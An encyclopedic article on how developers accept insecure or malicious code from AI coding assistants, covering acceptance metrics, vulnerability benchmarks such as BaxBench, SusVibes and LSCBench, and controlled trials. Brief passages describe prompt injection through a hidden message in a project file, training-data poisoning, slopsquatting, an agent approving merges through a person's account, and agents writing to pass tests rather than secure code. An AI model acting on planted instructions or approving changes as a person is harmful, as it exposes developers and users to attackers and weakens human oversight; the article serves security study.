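# Developers accepting insecure or malicious code from AI assistants

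## How AI-written code enters a program and who accepts it

AI coding assistants suggest or write code. Some complete the line a developer is typing, some answer questions in a chat window, and some edit a project's files directly. A coding agent is an assistant that works through many steps by itself, running commands and installing other people's software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

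Some of the code that AI assistants produce is harmful. It may contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit whether or not anyone intended it. It may call for software that does not exist, which leaves the name free for an attacker to claim. It may also be malicious, meaning that someone wrote or planted it to do harm. The code does damage only once a developer accepts it, which means letting it into the program by keeping it, installing it, approving a command or merging a change.

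### The path from suggestion to running software

A developer usually works on a copy of the program on their own machine. The shared version is in a repository, which keeps the full history of the code. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. Most developers also install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from a public package registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish to these registries, and one short command fetches a package along with the other packages it depends on.

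When a change is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same code) into another. Colleagues can comment on it before the merge. Teams commonly run automatic checks at this stage. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis searches the code for known kinds of flaw without running it. After the merge, the change goes out to users, in some companies automatically.

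Most tests ask whether the program does what its author wanted. Code can pass all of them and still be easy to attack.

### An accident, an invented name and an attack

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional developers do small programming tasks with an assistant. One task was to let the users of a service update their profiles. For one developer, the assistant wrote code that took the user's identity from the incoming request, which the sender controls, instead of from the server's record of who had logged in. Anyone could therefore rewrite anyone else's profile. An ordinary test would not reveal this accidental vulnerability, because an honest user sends their own identity. The developer saw the problem at once, but only 2 of the 14 caught any security issue that the task description didn't mention.

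Hallucinated packages cause a different problem. Suppose a developer asks how to read an obscure file format, and the assistant replies with a few lines of code and a command to install a package that has a plausible name but doesn't exist. At first, running the command only produces an error from the registry and wastes a minute. But once an attacker registers the name, a practice known as slopsquatting, the same command installs the attacker's code. Reading the suggestion more carefully would not help, because its text is the same in both cases. The developer has to check the registry, and even finding the package there doesn't show that it is safe.

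An attacker can also steer an assistant into suggesting harmful code. For example, a developer might ask an agent to set up a project whose instructions file contains a hidden message from an outsider, instructing AI tools to download and run a script from the outsider's server. The agent reads the file and proposes that command as if it were part of the setup. An attacker can also act much earlier, by planting bad examples in the model's training data. In both cases, the attacker chooses the harmful code deliberately and has good reason to make it look ordinary.

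### Where a person says yes

Developers can accept AI-written code with as little as one keystroke. In many editors, the assistant's suggestion appears as grey "ghost text" at the cursor, and pressing Tab inserts it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool at a large technology company, where developers could keep editing a suggestion after accepting it.

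Pasting code from a chat is more deliberate than accepting an editor's suggestion, since the developer has to choose a passage and decide where to put it. It is also harder to track, because editors do not usually log an "accept" when someone pastes. Anyone who wants to know how a chat answer was used has to compare it with the finished code.

Developers who use an agent accept actions as well as code. The agent pauses during a task to ask permission to run a command, read a file or reach the internet. Wu and colleagues point out that such an action can delete data or expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a later code review will not find it. The request also does not always show what it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's set-up script. The command is two words long and looks routine, but approving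 it authorises whatever the script contains.

Developers approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate in the company's own coding agent. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show much about how developers handle dangerous ones. Stronger evidence comes from a study Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a session and 13.6% refused it. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for an automated replacement for human approval, so people may well do better on real projects.

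Developers' own accounts are not very reassuring, however. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Since August 2026, an automated check has handled these approvals in new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. When the check is on, a person accepts a whole class of actions once, through a setting.

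A developer can install a package by typing the command, approving the agent's command, or keeping a new line in the file that lists the project's packages so that the next build fetches the package. Unlike other ways of adding code, installing a package can run the package's own code during installation, in which case accepting the code and running it happen in one step.

Merging a pull request is the most formal way to accept code, and it is often supposed to involve a second person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined merges at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. Before a change could enter the main program, the company required it to pass tests and static checks and to be approved from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges in the two weeks from 3 October 2026, excluding those by an automatic updating tool, met this rule. For 71 of them,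 the only approval was submitted by a coding agent through Manji's account. Some such approvals conveyed Manji's decision and others rested on the agent's assessment, but nobody recorded which was which.

The uncertainty about who accepts AI-written code extends beyond that one small firm. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public GitHub projects and found that, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agent code receives more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

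### What counts as accepted

Studies of acceptance report percentages that look alike but measure different events. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) defines the accept rate as the number of completions that users accept with the Tab key divided by the number shown. The researchers work at JetBrains, which makes programming editors, and the accept rate in their product was 31%. The paper also tracks the ratio of completed code, which is the share of all symbols written that completion inserts.

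The accept rate can rise without a rise in the ratio of completed code. When JetBrains added a filter that hid unpromising suggestions, the accept rate rose by between 33% and 48% relative to its earlier level, depending on the programming language. The ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Developers accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but there was no sign that more AI-written code entered their programs.

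Developers may edit or delete a suggestion after pressing Tab to accept it, so the acceptance rate also depends on what is counted. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) logged 55 programming students who used a completion tool. The average student kept 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and then edited 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. Hutchison and colleagues class the edited suggestions as rejections, which gives an acceptance rate of about 25%. Counting every press of Tab, as JetBrains does, gives about 48% for the same students. The stricter count can mislead about security, because it treats a vulnerable suggestion as rejected even if the developer only renamed a variable and left the vulnerability in place.

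Another approach is to look at what remains when the work is finished, which is the submitted solution in an experiment and the commit in a real project. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from public repositories whose developers had agreed to logging. Of the code that the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, or 65.4% excluding code that an agent itself replaced along the way. Where agents wrote practically all of the committed code, 65.0% of their code reached a commit, including the replaced code in the total. Baumann and colleagues note that this higher share could reflect better output or laxer scrutiny, and the figure doesn't show which.

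For pull requests, the unit of acceptance is a whole change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Projects merged 71% of them, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. A merged change may contain one line or thousands, and colleagues may have corrected it several times before it was merged. The difference between a 31% accept rate for completions and a 71% merge rate therefore does not show that developers are more lenient with pull requests.

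Some researchers also study how long the code lasts after the merge. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show that the answer depends heavily on the method of analysis. They compared code from Devin, an autonomous agent, with human code across many projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 defensible analyses showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 of the 22 did.

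Package registries count downloads, which can overstate how many people accepted a malicious package. Automated systems download packages too, so a thousand downloads need not mean that a thousand people installed it.

### From suggestions to harm

Acceptance is the middle link in a simple chain:

> share of suggestions that ship harmful code = share that are harmful × share of those that developers accept × share of those that later checks miss

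Each factor is conditional on the one before. With $H$ for a harmful suggestion, $A$ for acceptance and $M$ for a miss by every later check, the chain reads

$$P(H, A, M) = P(H) \times P(A \mid H) \times P(M \mid H, A)$$

In a hypothetical example, an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 (10%) are harmful. Developers accept 30 of those (30%). Tests, static analysis and review miss 12 of the 30 (40%), and those 12 reach users. That is 1.2% of all suggestions (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.012).

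The middle factor has to be the acceptance rate for harmful suggestions, which few studies of everyday use report. Suppose that developers in the example accept half of the 900 harmless suggestions. They then accept 480 of the 1,000 overall, and using this 48% in the chain instead of the 30% would predict about 19 harmful suggestions in the finished program rather than 12. The overall rate would give too low a prediction if developers accept harmful code more often than harmless code because it is unusually convincing, as code from a careful attacker may be. The last factor needs similar caution, because a scanner's success on a broad sample of vulnerable code will overstate its value if developers have already rejected the obvious flaws and only the subtle ones remain.

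It also matters what one divides by. Baumann and colleagues ran a static analysis tool on the code before and after each commit and counted the new warnings per thousand committed lines. A rate of this kind describes accepted code. In the invented example it corresponds to 30 harmful suggestions out of 480 accepted, or 6.25%, although 10% of what the assistant suggested was harmful. (How often real assistants suggest vulnerable code is a separate question, with its own measurements.)

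Improving one factor can also make another worse. A better scanner that cut misses from 40% to 20% would reduce the total from 12 to 6. But if developers became less careful because they trusted the scanner, and accepted 60% of the harmful suggestions instead of 30%, the total would return to 12.

The chain assumes that the checks come before the harm, but a malicious package can act while it installs, and an agent's command takes effect as soon as the developer approves it. Unless the machine is isolated, no later check can prevent the harm, so the last factor is 1. If all the harmful suggestions in the example were of this kind, 30 of the 1,000 would do damage.

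## How often assistants suggest vulnerable code

Researchers can measure the share of harmful suggestions without involving developers. They give a model a programming task, run the code it writes, and then attack that code. On one demanding set of tasks, the two newest agents in a September 2026 comparison wrote working code more than 80% of the time, but more than half of that working code had the vulnerability being tested for. These tasks are riskier than everyday programming, so the share of vulnerable code is probably lower among ordinary suggestions.

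### A database query, unsafe and safe

Many programs look up records by sending a database a command in SQL, the standard language for such queries. Suppose a developer asks for a function that finds a customer's orders by name. An assistant might write this line of Python:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

The line inserts whatever the user typed into the text of the command. This works for Smith, but the apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quoted name too early, so the database parses the remaining letters as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker can exploit this flaw by typing a name that continues with valid SQL, and may be able to read every other customer's orders. The flaw is called SQL injection. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) defines it as user input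 that the database can interpret as SQL rather than as data. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

The safe version is no harder to write:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", (name,))
```

Here the database library receives the command and the name separately and ensures that the database treats the name only as a name. A test that looks up Smith's orders passes with either version.

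### Why models write the unsafe version

Models learn to program largely from public code, which contains many insecure examples. Jost and colleagues cite a study in which Siddiq and colleagues analyzed three training sets and found 44 kinds of "security smell", a code pattern that often signals a weakness. Two of the 44 also appeared in suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early and widely used assistant.

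Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench). They took real projects with known vulnerabilities, removed the code around each vulnerability and had six coding agents rewrite it. Security experts on the team then audited 20 failed attempts per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the most word-for-word copies. Models can evidently repeat vulnerable code even after a fix has been published.

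The code already in a project may also lead an agent to repeat the old flaw. All six agents did at least as well on security when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in a single function, even though the larger job produced more code that didn't work. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that the code surrounding a single missing function leads the agent to reproduce the original design, but they did not test this explanation.

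Another cause is that developers usually describe what the program should do and leave out what it must prevent. Some protections are part of competent programming anyway, such as checking that data fits into the memory set aside for it. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure. The figure was 0.7% for tasks where the program might reveal private information, and 2.4% for tasks where an attacker might trick a server into fetching an address of the attacker's choice. To prevent either, someone must decide which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse, and the requests included no such rules.

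*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) separates two reasons a model may leave out a security protection. The model may be unable to write it, or the request may not have said it was needed. Farinha has a stake in the second explanation, having developed the catalogue of security requirements that the paper evaluates. The LSCBench study gives that explanation some support. Most of the agents it tested did better when the request asked for security, although most of their solutions were still insecure or didn't work.

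Wu, Ge and colleagues suspect that agents neglect security partly because developers train them to pass tests, which mostly check whether code works. In one case that fits this explanation, Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, had to rebuild a service that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote its own test, found and fixed a bug with corrupt files, and then expanded the test from 27 to 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the default mode of a file-reading library, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed all the tests.

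In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two generations of Google's Gemini with SWE-agent, a research framework that lets a model edit files and run commands. Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for 37.1% of tasks, about twice the 18.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On tasks that all the compared models had solved, its rate of secure solutions was only 1.3 times its predecessor's, and with two other frameworks it was lower. This also shows that models' ability to write working code and their ability to write secure code can improve at different speeds, but it doesn't isolate training as the reason.

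### How researchers measure the rate

*BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) gives models 28 descriptions of web application back ends, the parts that run on the server. Models must build each one in each of 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Functional tests check that the application does what the description says. The researchers then run real attacks against it and record whether any succeeds.

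The usual headline figure is the share of tasks for which the code both works and resists the attacks. Resistance alone would be a poor measure, because a program that does nothing is very hard to attack. If $F$ is the share of tasks with working code and $S$ the share with code that is both working and secure, then

$$\text{vulnerable share of working code} = 1 - \frac{S}{F}$$

This ratio is the more useful number for a developer who tries the code, sees that it works and keeps it.

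Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from the history of public Python projects. They looked for changes that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version just before each fix and deleted the whole feature containing the vulnerability. An agent then had to write the feature from a description that did not mention the flaw. They kept a task only if the human-written code from before the fix passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. That left 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness.

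LSCBench uses a similar method for 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, with three tasks of different sizes for each. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that many of the inherited security tests checked the program's text rather than its behaviour, so adding the right comment was sometimes enough to pass. They rewrote the tests as attacks on the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as a comment, which doesn't affect how the code runs, and required the security test to still fail.

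Static analysis takes less work than attacking the program. A scanner can search for many weaknesses at once, but it sometimes flags safe code and misses real flaws. It might flag the unsafe query above even if the name could only come from a fixed list inside the program. It might also miss a page that shows private data to strangers, since each line of the page's code can look normal. A successful attack is better proof that a flaw is real, though a failed one rules out only the attack the researchers tried.

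### Results from 2021 to late 2026

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs in situations where serious weaknesses were likely. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable, according to Jost and colleagues' account of the study. This is the best-known figure, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The programs were short, and the model behind Copilot was far weaker than today's models.

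The first BaxBench results were no better. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, produced working code for 62% of tasks, and on average the researchers could attack about half of each model's working programs. Later models do better. Farinha ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the 28 descriptions with one framework. Of the 26 programs that worked, 17 were also secure, which left 35% open to attack. When Claude Opus 4.7 ran as an agent, 30% of its working programs were open to attack with one framework and 25% with another. These samples are small, with one attempt per task, but the share of Opus 4.5 programs that were both working and secure, 61%, is close to the published BaxBench result of 56%.

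SusVibes is considerably harder. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, solving 57.0% of the tasks. It solved only 11.8% of all tasks securely, so 79% of its working code was vulnerable.

The security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on an adapted version with 200 tasks. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gives the results for the first half of 2026, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives those for September. The table lists some of these results alongside LSCBench results from October. The last column shows the share of working code that is secure.

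| Benchmark | Model (agent) | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | Claude Sonnet 4 (Claude Code) | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| | GPT-5.5 (Cursor) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| | Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
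| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max (Claude Code) | 89.3% | 22.0% | 25% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Claude Code) | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5 had the best security result on LSCBench, producing working, secure code on 25.1% of tasks. Agents have improved. With the same agent software, Claude Code, the share of working code that was secure on Endor Labs' tasks rose from 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. But the three strongest models on security are within a few points of each other, and more than half of the working code from each is vulnerable.

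Endor Labs sells security products for coding agents, so it benefits commercially from low scores. LSCBench is valuable partly because it comes from a different group, at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model listed under both benchmarks in the table, has almost the same secure share in each, but the instructions differed. Endor Labs tells agents to follow good security practice, while the LSCBench tasks don't mention security.

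The scores also depend on how memorised answers are treated. The vulnerabilities in SusVibes and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Endor Labs counts a solution as a failure if its reviewing system, which includes a language model, concludes that the agent recalled or looked up the published fix. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the scores both ways. With recalled fixes included, Claude Opus 5 rises from 32.4% to 46.4% secure and overtakes Fable 5.1, which rises from 37.4% to 41.3%. The lower scores are probably the better guide to new software, which has no published fix to recall. Scores also differ slightly between reports, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) puts Fable 5.1 at 36.9% rather than 37.4%.

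### Risky tasks and imperfect tests

None of these percentages can be used directly in the chain as the share of all suggestions that are harmful. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human programmer once implemented insecurely. For LSCBench, Wu, Ge and colleagues ranked public vulnerabilities by the size of the fix and of the project, and favoured the hardest. Much everyday code, such as a function that formats a date, gives an attacker little to exploit. If one suggestion in twenty involved a comparable risk, and half of those were vulnerable, 2.5% of all suggestions would contain flaws of this kind.

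There is no single rate of vulnerable AI code, and the choice of tasks can change the measured rate greatly. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, with five attempts at each and a prompt that asked only for working code. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts and was both working and secure in 86.7%, so only about 8% of the working code was vulnerable. The model differs from those in the table, so the tasks may not account for the whole gap.

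SusVibes can't show whether agents are worse than people, either. Zhao and colleagues selected only tasks where the human-written code before the fix failed the security tests, so the original programmers would score zero. A fair comparison would require people and assistants to attempt the same new tasks.

A "secure" result also doesn't rule out flaws that nobody tested for. Each BaxBench description comes with one to four security tests, and the whole benchmark covers 13 types of weakness. Some passes are wrong. On another benchmark, DualGauge, where a language model judges the test results, Farinha found two tasks whose code had not run properly under test, but the judge had read the code and passed it on every security test.

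Other errors make agents look worse than they are. A security test taken from a historical fix may check for details specific to that fix, and so reject a different solution that is just as safe. Zhao and colleagues checked their security tests by hand and revised those with this problem, and Endor Labs excludes a small set of overly strict tasks from its scores. Functional tests can also penalise cautious code. In one of Farinha's runs, an application required passwords of at least eight characters and failed because the test used a five-character one.

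The scores also don't reflect how serious a flaw is. In one SusVibes task, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework. In some cases the check returned at once instead of doing the usual slow calculation, so an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed. This helps an attacker choose targets, but it doesn't let anyone log in. The benchmark counts it as one failure, the same as a flaw that exposes the whole database.

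## Trials comparing developers with and without an assistant

Benchmarks measure the code that assistants write when nobody edits it, but a developer may reject or repair a vulnerable suggestion, and may also write vulnerabilities without any help. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, points out that insecure output from a model does not by itself show that people working with the model ship more insecure code. To test whether they do, researchers give developers the same task with and without an assistant and compare the finished programs.

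The main evidence comes from five trials published between 2022 and 2026, not counting one in which researchers deliberately poisoned the assistant. One of the five found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code. The other four found no clear difference in security, although in one of them the assistant doubled the number of people who finished a difficult task. All five used models that are now well out of date.

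### Early trials, mostly with students

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) was the first randomised trial on this question. Its 58 student participants had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, where a small memory-handling mistake can let an attacker take over a program. Half had an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Three of the researchers then marked the security flaws in every submission without knowing which group it came from.

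With so few people, failing to find a difference would have been weak evidence that there was none. The researchers therefore used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. The test starts from the assumption that the assisted group's average rate of severe flaws per line, $\mu_A$, is more than 10% above the control group's, $\mu_C$:

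$$H_0: \mu_A > 1.10 \times \mu_C$$

The researchers tested the assumption that the assistant raises the rate of critical bugs by more than 10%, which they would reject if the p-value fell below the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a runnable program, and 0.06 for functions that also passed the tests. The evidence for the trial's well-known conclusion, that the assistant raised the rate by at most 10%, is therefore borderline. The result also depends on how flaws are counted, because the assisted students had fewer severe flaws per line but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 against 2.09).

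*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that a smaller share of participants with an assistant wrote secure code on four of five tasks. The study gave 47 people, mostly undergraduates, short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. It randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant based on a Codex model and the other 14 no assistant. The share who wrote secure code was 21% with the assistant and 43% without it for encrypting a message, 3% and 21% for signing one, 12% and 29% for opening files safely, and 36% and 50% for adding a record to a database. Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed.

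The file task shows how this happened. Participants had to write a function that opens files in one directory, /safedir, and refuses all others. The assistant often suggested checking only that the requested path began with /safedir. But a path can begin that way and then use ".." to leave the directory, so the check allows access to files elsewhere on the machine. Participants who avoided this mistake tended to know about the problem already or to find it while searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less.

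On every task, the assisted participants also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their code's security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, however. Some tests on single tasks gave p-values below 0.05. But when the researchers adjusted for experience and multiple comparisons, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task, and the p-value for all tasks together was 0.056. The control group was also small, with each person making up 7% of it. The paper gives two different figures for the share of the control group whose code for the database task was open to SQL injection, 7% in the text and 21% in the results table. The figure for the assisted group is 36% in both places.

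In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, nearly all students, solve one C problem with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Two reviewers scored each working solution from 0 (every flaw they were looking for) to 100 (none of those flaws). On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without.

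The claim that assistants improve security on hard problems comes from this result. The gap is 1.5 flaws out of a possible 12, and chance could easily produce it (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who solved both problems, 8 scored higher on the one they did with Copilot and 9 on the one they did without it.

### Professional Java developers with Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional developers, recruited through a freelancing website, on tasks involving security APIs. These are ready-made sets of functions for jobs such as encryption and login. Programmers use them to avoid inventing their own protections, but the APIs are easy to use incorrectly.

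Each developer did two tasks in Java. The simpler one was to open an encrypted connection to a server with JSSE, Java's own library for this. The harder one was to write a program that gets permission to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. It used Google OAuth, which lets people allow a program to read their Google data without giving it their password.

Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without. The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups of 11, so that 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 without, and half of the participants started with each task. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Participants could search the web in both conditions and knew that the researchers would judge their code on security as well as on whether it worked. The researchers recorded participants' screens and excluded five people for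 breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the unaided task.

Copilot helped people write working code. Everyone completed the connection task, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. The effect on success was statistically significant after adjusting for experience (p = 0.007).

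Two reviewers then checked the programs that worked, or nearly worked, for known misuses of the two APIs. None of these programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 19 developers without Copilot and 18 with it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or left the version open, which may allow an insecure one. Two developers without Copilot and one with it turned off the check of the server's identity. On the Gmail task, five kinds of misuse appeared in both conditions. For example, every program left out the random value used to confirm that a reply matches the program's own request. A sixth misuse, sending data over an unencrypted connection, appeared only in two programs written without Copilot.

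#### A missing check on the server's name

All 44 connection programs contained the same misuse, a missing hostname verification step. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate, a signed document that states which site it belongs to. The program should check that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, and that the name in the certificate matches the server it meant to reach. The second check is hostname verification. Web browsers do both. JSSE checks the signature by default, but on this kind of connection it checks the name only if the programmer turns that check on.

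Suppose a shop's app sends card details to the shop's payment server over a café's Wi-Fi. An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi diverts the connection to their own server, which presents a valid certificate for a website the attacker owns. A trusted authority has signed the certificate, so the app accepts it. The app then encrypts the card details and sends them to the attacker, who can pass them on to the shop so the payment goes through as usual.

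Three lines, run before the connection starts, prevent this:

```java
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

With this setting, Java compares the names and refuses the connection if they differ. A test that connects to the correct server passes with or without these lines.

The researchers had set up each machine so that JSSE's default signature check would work, and 41 of the 44 developers left it on. None added the check on the name, which JSSE does not do by default. The library's defaults mattered far more than whether the developer had Copilot.

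#### What the developers thought of their code

After each task, participants said how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. On the connection task, 3 of the 22 people without Copilot disagreed, as did 1 of the 22 with it. On the Gmail task, 5 people without Copilot and 2 with it disagreed. In total, developers recognised their code as insecure in 11 of 88 answers. That count may be too high, because some of the five people without Copilot who doubted their Gmail program may have been judging one that didn't work.

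Developers with Copilot were less likely to recognise a problem, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the two tasks, 31 of 44 answers in each condition agreed that the solution was secure. The developers were overconfident with or without the assistant, so this trial doesn't confirm Perry and colleagues' finding that an assistant makes people more overconfident.

The developers also rarely mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot. Seven of the 44 did, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review a finished Gmail program from a security perspective. Copilot's recommendations included encrypted storage for credentials, but the developer ended the task without changing anything.

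Since no program was fully secure, with or without Copilot, that result shows that these APIs are hard to use safely but not whether Copilot helped or did harm. The counts of individual misuses are more informative, and they barely differ between the two groups. With 22 people in each group, though, the trial could have missed a moderate effect on the misuses that some developers avoided.

### Web developers with Gemini

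Jost and colleagues ran the largest of the five trials. They recruited developers through Upwork, another freelancing website, and analysed 53 who used no AI, 53 who used the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 who used the paid version. Each developer wrote the parts of a Python web application that let users register, log in, and add or delete links. Everyone was instructed to pay attention to security. Reviewers gave a point for each of five vulnerabilities that a working solution avoided.

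The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077 across the three groups), but the trial was too small to reliably detect less than a medium-sized effect. The results for individual vulnerabilities are more revealing than the overall scores. The table shows the share of working solutions that contained each vulnerability.

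| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker put text on a page so that a visitor's browser runs it as code. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as one to delete their links.

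Gemini seems to have helped with password storage and SQL injection, which have standard remedies that many developers know. But almost every program was vulnerable to request forgery, with or without Gemini. In a survey afterwards, 19 participants said they had taken steps against SQL injection, and only 4 said they had done so against request forgery. This resembles the benchmark results, where models were worst at protections that the request did not mention.

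Participants in all three groups rated the security of their own code similarly, at 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. More experienced programmers were somewhat better at avoiding vulnerabilities. In the paper's main regression table, about five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a given vulnerability by 23%, although the text also gives a figure of 43%.

The groups may not have been fully comparable. The researchers excluded 30 people who finished the task but broke the rules about AI, including 14 from the free Gemini group but only 7 from the group without AI. The paper also does not describe the assignment to groups as random.

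### Why the results differ

The five trials used different measures, so the numbers in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Participants | Assistant | Did researchers ask for security? | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | Not stressed | 2.09 severe flaws per function | 2.21 |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | Called the tasks security-related | 14–50% secure, depending on task | 3–36% |
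| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot (Codex) | Yes | Median scores of 81.8 (easier task) and 41.7 (harder) | 81.8 and 54.2 |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini | Yes | 1.81 of 5 | 2.07 (free), 2.26 (paid) |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot (GPT-4o) | Yes | None fully secure | None fully secure |

Part of the disagreement may be noise. The overall results from Perry and colleagues and from Jost and colleagues were in opposite directions, and both narrowly missed statistical significance. Small trials would be expected to vary like this if the true effect of these assistants was close to zero.

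There are also reasons to expect real differences, and a simple model helps to show them. Let $h$ be the rate of flaws in code that people write themselves, $m$ the rate in suggestions that they keep, and $s$ the share of the finished code that comes from suggestions. If the assistant doesn't change how people write the rest, then

$$\text{assisted rate} - \text{unaided rate} = (1-s)h + sm - h = s(m - h)$$

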